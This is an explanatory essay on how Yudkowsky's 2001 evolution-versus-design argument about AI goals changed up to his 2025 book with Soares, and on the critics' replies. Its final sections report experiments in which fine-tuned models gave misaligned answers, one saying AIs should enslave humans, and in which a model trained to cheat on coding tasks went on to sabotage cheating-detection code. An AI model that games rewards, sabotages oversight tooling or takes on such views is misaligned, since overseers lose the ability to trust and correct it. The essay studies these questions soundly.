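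Hibbard replied in a second message (2003) that the example describes a Bayesian mechanism for reinforcement learning but doesn't show that such learning emerges from Bayesian reasoning. This is a fair criticism. The AI already has a hypothesis to test and a way to pick out flashes and noises, and it finds out within seconds whether its one action worked. It is much harder to tell which of thousands of earlier actions led to a success. This is called the credit assignment problem, and Hibbard thought reasoning had evolved to solve it.

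Hibbard also argued that learning came before reasoning in the evolution of brains. This is less persuasive because, as the blob story shows, evolution can build only what it can reach through steps that are useful at the time, while a designer can start somewhere else.

Hibbard and Yudkowsky were closer on selfishness than their exchange suggests. Hibbard wanted an AI to start with simple measures of human happiness as its values and elaborate them through learning, much as a baby's love for its mother grows out of warmth, milk and smiles. Such an AI would learn from rewards, but the rewards would depend on how people were doing. Hibbard also complained that the institute had not rigorously defined words such as "valid" and "good". This was harder to answer, and Yudkowsky conceded that CFAI was "confessedly incomplete". If Hibbard was right about reinforcement, an AI's goals would also depend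 on its training, and its programmers could not simply write down a supergoal and expect the rest to follow.

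## What did Yudkowsky later keep from the story, and what did he give up?

Yudkowsky kept the story's account of evolution almost unchanged but gave up much of the theory of goals around it. The largest change is in how he uses evolution. In 2001 he contrasted it with design to show what a designed mind would lack, whereas in their 2025 book he and Nate Soares use it as the main model for how companies now produce AI.

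On his website, Yudkowsky tells readers to regard anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person" with the same name, and adds, "I do not share his opinions." CFAI came out in June 2001, so the disavowal covers it. He can't reject everything in it, since he plainly still believes in mutation and selection. He is warning people not to quote the book as his current view, without specifying which claims he rejects.

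Readers disagreed about how much of CFAI to discard. In *CFAI doc in SIAI FAQ*, a LessWrong discussion from about ten years after the book, one commenter accepted that CFAI was obsolete but knew a few people at the institute who thought it made important points found nowhere else. Another singled out "Beyond Anthropomorphism", the chapter after the blob story, for arguing that resentment of servitude is a trait of evolved minds, not of minds in general.

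### Taste buds instead of blobs

In November 2007, Yudkowsky restated the story's account of evolution in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, using taste buds instead of blobs. Fifty thousand years ago, a liking for sugar and fat led people to the scarcest and most valuable food. People still have that liking, though calories are now plentiful and often harmful. He wrote that someone who deliberately tried to spread their genes would never eat a cookie unless they were starving. The cookie eater is like the adding machine that still adds 4 to 63 after 68 has become the best number.

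The essay also repeats the point about purposes and causes. Taste buds exist because a long line of ancestors liked sugar and had children, not because of a future meal. A screwdriver is different, because its designer pictured a screw before making the tool.

Yudkowsky then adds a point missing from the 2001 story, that the designer's purpose explains why the screwdriver exists but isn't anywhere in the screwdriver. The tool won't reshape itself to fit a different kind of screw, and a murderer can use it as a weapon. If having a designer guarantees so little about what is inside the finished thing, the 2001 contrast between evolved and designed minds is weaker than it looked, though the essay applies the point only to tools.

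### From goals to optimization

The theory of goals changed more. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), Yudkowsky dates his break with his earlier thinking to when he understood the general idea of an optimization process, though he no longer remembered the year. In 2002 he still thought of natural selection and intelligence as opposites, one blind and the other able to look ahead, much as in the blob story. Then he tried to write a science-fiction story about a physical effect that reached back through time and forced a particular outcome. The effect had no mind and had not evolved, but it still steered events. This third example helped him see that each of the three "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible".

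This is close to the 2001 definition of goal-oriented behavior, and both definitions fit the thermostat and the blob with a heat reflex. In 2001, though, Yudkowsky treated such behavior as a primitive forerunner of real goals, which belong to a mind with a picture of what it wants. By 2008 he thought the word "goal" had misled him. People who hear it imagine someone who wants something and can have second thoughts. They then find it natural to talk about the wisdom needed to choose between goals, or about an AI realizing that its goals aren't what its programmers meant. Such talk makes no sense for the effect in his science-fiction story, which simply brings about its outcome.

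CFAI's remedy for bad supergoals was an AI that could have second thoughts of this kind. The 2008 essay doesn't rule out building one. But a designer would have to specify both the process that does the reconsidering and what that process steers toward, because calling the AI intelligent doesn't specify either.

The new idea also made the danger more definite to Yudkowsky. He recalls recommending Friendly AI in 2001 as a precaution, when he didn't think he knew whether a superintelligence could really turn everything within its reach into paperclips. He later thought an optimizer would steer toward whatever its utility function, which scores possible outcomes, happened to rate highest. He also concluded that an AI he had designed in 1997 would have wiped out humanity and left behind generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

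A commenter called Roko doubted that every mind is an optimizer in this sense. Asked for a counterexample, Roko described a program that switches forever between two states. Shane, another commenter, answered that the program maximizes a utility function that rewards switching. Roko replied that if a utility function can score whole histories, every agent trivially maximizes something. Davis had made much the same complaint about "trying to maximize expected fitness". Yudkowsky answered that not all minds are good optimizers and that humans in particular are "hacks". On that view, optimization comes in degrees, and the blob ranks near the bottom.

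CFAI's arithmetic held up better than its vocabulary. In 2010 a LessWrong commenter described the chapter on goals as "hand-made expected utility maximisation". Maximizing expected utility means scoring each possible outcome, weighting each score by the outcome's probability, and choosing the action with the highest total. CFAI's rule for passing desirability back from ends to means is a homemade version of this. Yudkowsky had already conceded in 2004 that his younger self knew the math but not the standard names, and had made up "silly names" of his own.

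### A new target for Friendliness

That remark comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), in which Yudkowsky revised what a Friendly AI should aim at. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, though the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would satisfy his request but wouldn't help him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. He proposes that the first superintelligence should act on the volition of humanity as a whole. It would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and act where those wishes agreed.

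Yudkowsky had once thought that programmers' gut answers might be enough, but he now wrote that the programmers were "ordinary shmucks" who deserved no larger vote than anyone else. He judged his earlier theory "not even close" to right, but he saw the foundations of the new theory in it, since both rely on an AI that can recover from its makers' mistakes.

He also remained hostile to lists of rules, for a reason that fits the blob story. He argued that human psychology contains hundreds of drives, so an AI given ten moral principles would disregard everything they left out. Evolution built those drives one at a time, as it built the adding machine's reflexes, which is a good reason to doubt that any short formula would sum them up.

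He had become harsher about breeding AIs. He no longer suggested that precautions would probably make it work, and he listed directed evolution among the ways to wipe out the human species. He also worried about training. He warned that an AI trained to make humans smile might acquire a goal that it could satisfy by covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. During training, that goal and the intended one would have earned the same reward.

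### Evolution as the model for training

This worry is at the center of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, the institute's president. In 2001 Yudkowsky had pictured programmers deliberately building a goal system, but nobody writes down the goals of today's AI models. Companies produce these models mostly by gradient descent, which repeatedly calculates how changing each of a network's billions of numbers would affect its performance and adjusts them all slightly to improve it. Yudkowsky and Soares say such minds are "grown rather than crafted", and they use human evolution to predict the result. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares gave the food example again. A taste for sweet and fatty things led our ancestors to eat healthily, until people invented Oreos and Doritos. He expects that, in the same way, today's AIs probably won't stay helpful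 once they have much greater powers.

The book's online supplement also covers the blob's path from reflexes to wanting. *The Road to Wanting* begins with a rock that rolls downhill without wanting anything in the relevant sense. Using the same test as in 2001, Yudkowsky and Soares would call the rock's behavior "wantlike" if it kept changing course to get around ravines on its way to the bottom.

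After the thermostat, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a wasp that the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre studied. She drags a cricket to her burrow and inspects the burrow before pulling the cricket inside. Whenever Fabre moved the cricket a few inches while she was inside, she dragged it back and inspected the burrow again, up to forty times. A wasp from another colony of the same species stopped inspecting after two or three rounds. Yudkowsky and Soares admit they can't tell whether this wasp learned from experience or merely had slightly better fixed rules. An observer of the adding machine has the same difficulty until the machine encounters 61. Their last animal is the beaver, which they guess can hold a broad aim, such as stopping a leak, and try different twigs when the first ones break.

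| The 2001 story | *The Road to Wanting* | How it behaves |
|---|---|---|
| Swimming blob | Rock rolling downhill | Moves without steering |
| Blob with heat and cold reflexes | Thermostat | Steers by fixed reactions |
| Adding machine with a list of reflexes | Wasp that repeats her inspection | Copes only with familiar cases |
| Adding machine that subtracts | Beaver mending a dam | Copes with new cases too |

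The two texts differ most in the last row. The 2001 story focuses on why a general mechanism is hard to evolve, while the supplement emphasizes that such mechanisms have evolved repeatedly, because even a little imagination and planning helps an animal survive. If training also favors whatever works against the widest range of obstacles, it should push AIs toward such mechanisms too.

Yudkowsky also no longer treats mental imagery as necessary for wanting. In *Resources for Chapter 3*, he and Soares say an AI wants an outcome if it reliably steers toward that outcome, anticipating obstacles and adapting to them, whether or not it has anything like human desires.

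### Wanting without selfishness

None of this contradicts the 2001 claim that a designed mind need not be selfish. An AI could want something intensely without caring about itself. The AI that Yudkowsky and Soares fear in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* steers toward something that looks pointless to us, and human extinction is a side effect, not an act of resentment. CFAI's traffic controller was already dangerous in this way.

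The later argument applies the same reasoning to a different trait. If self-regard comes from a particular evolutionary history, so does kindness. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, Yudkowsky and Soares call friendship a distant echo of our ancestors' need for allies. In 2001, Yudkowsky emphasized the reassuring point that a mind without that history has no reason to be selfish. By 2025, he was emphasizing the alarming point that it has no reason to be a friend either.

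The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich still defend the reassuring half of the story. *The Selfish Machine* is their response to Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who argued that AI systems will undergo natural selection and acquire drives for self-preservation and dominance. In *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)*, Boudry (2026) summarizes their view: they expect AI to have no selfish instincts unless people let it evolve by blind natural selection. Even if they are right, their view doesn't rebut the 2025 book, because its argument doesn't depend on AI having selfish instincts.

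Training weakens one of CFAI's supporting arguments, that complicated instincts don't appear unplanned in source code. This is true of code that people write, but gradient descent builds complicated machinery that nobody planned. Yudkowsky's example of breeding AIs for chess is a better guide to training, because the traits in that example depended on what the selection rewarded.

### How good is the analogy?

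Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, made one of the best-known cases against using evolution to predict AI. The "sharp left turn" is a feared moment when an AI's abilities suddenly leap ahead and the methods that kept it safe stop working. Those who expect one often cite humans, who went from stone tools to spaceflight in a very short time by evolutionary standards. Pope attributes that leap to a peculiarity of evolution, which is that in most species death erases nearly everything a brain has learned. At a conservative two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in twenty years. Once humans could pass on even a ten-thousandth of their learning through culture, knowledge grew about 100,000 times faster than genes could accumulate it. AI developers don't throw away learning on this scale, so they can't get a similar leap by starting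 to keep it. Pope compares evolution to a carmaker whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, a failure from which other carmakers have nothing to learn.

Pope's argument about values is more relevant to the cookie. Yudkowsky and Soares treat humans as a system that evolution trained in one environment and released into another. Pope replies that each person's brain learns from scratch during life. A modern child and an ancestral child are two separate training runs on different experiences, so their different behavior doesn't show how one trained system would act in a new setting. This is a strong objection to using ice cream to predict how AIs will behave. But the same genes make sugar, rather than reproduction itself, rewarding to both children, so the mismatch in the blob story doesn't depend on comparing training with release.

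*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that Pope's standard would rule out almost any historical comparison, since almost all of them involve some mechanism that doesn't carry over exactly, and nobody discards them all. That is a fair objection to Pope's claim that evolution isn't even useful as an illustration, but it doesn't restore evolution as evidence about AI. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a later review of the dispute, traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how far AIs will act on their own rather than under supervision, and reaches a mostly pessimistic conclusion.

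Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu attacked the 2025 book itself in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), on the blog of their AI company, Mechanize. They argue that natural selection can adjust only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns in its lifetime. Gradient descent adjusts every connection in the network directly, so it is more like a person's upbringing. Someone raised where everyone considers lending at interest immoral will very likely think so too, and in that case people do get what they train for.

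Yudkowsky and Soares accept the difference but draw the opposite conclusion. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* notes that natural selection had only about 750 megabytes of DNA to work with, too little for a complete guide to when lying is safe. Making people who really cared about honesty was therefore a simple way to make people who looked honest. Gradient descent has room for vast numbers of conversational patterns, and can produce friendly behavior without real friendliness. They also advise caution with biological analogies in general.

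Both sides are partly right. Finer control does bring behavior closer to what the trainers reward, as Barnett and colleagues say. But better control over an adding machine's answers won't reveal whether it subtracts or follows a list. Training on a wider range of numbers would help, because it would leave fewer cases like 61. Modern models do train on an enormous range of human writing, and the blob story has nothing comparable.

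### Six thousand pieces of bad code

Experiments can test part of this directly. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 coding requests, paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. The data had nothing to do with ethics or with AI's place in the world. They then asked it unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight questions they had selected, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including some that said AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the retrained model's rate was about 6%.

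The effect almost disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for the same flawed code for a computer security class. The writer's apparent intentions therefore seem to have mattered, since the bad code alone was not enough to produce the effect. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) later trained models, some of them very small, on bad medical advice and similar texts, and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. At OpenAI, Miles Wang and colleagues (2025) traced the effect to patterns of activity inside the model, including one they called a "toxic persona", and found that training on a few hundred good examples could reverse it.

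Yudkowsky and Soares can cite this as a case where training produced something nobody had asked for. But the answers sound like a villain from human fiction, which fits the view of Barnett and colleagues that AI misbehavior is "distinctly human, not alien". Most of the answers were also harmless, and a nasty reply is far from the steady steering that Yudkowsky and Soares call wanting. A result from Anthropic comes closer to that. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about how to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating earned a reward. When they later asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it sabotaged the work 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting prevented most of the wider misbehavior, though the model still learned to cheat.

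These results also complicate the 2001 argument that self-regard comes either from natural selection or from a reckless programmer. A model that learns from human writing may pick up self-regard by imitation, even if it did not evolve and no programmer recklessly built that trait in.
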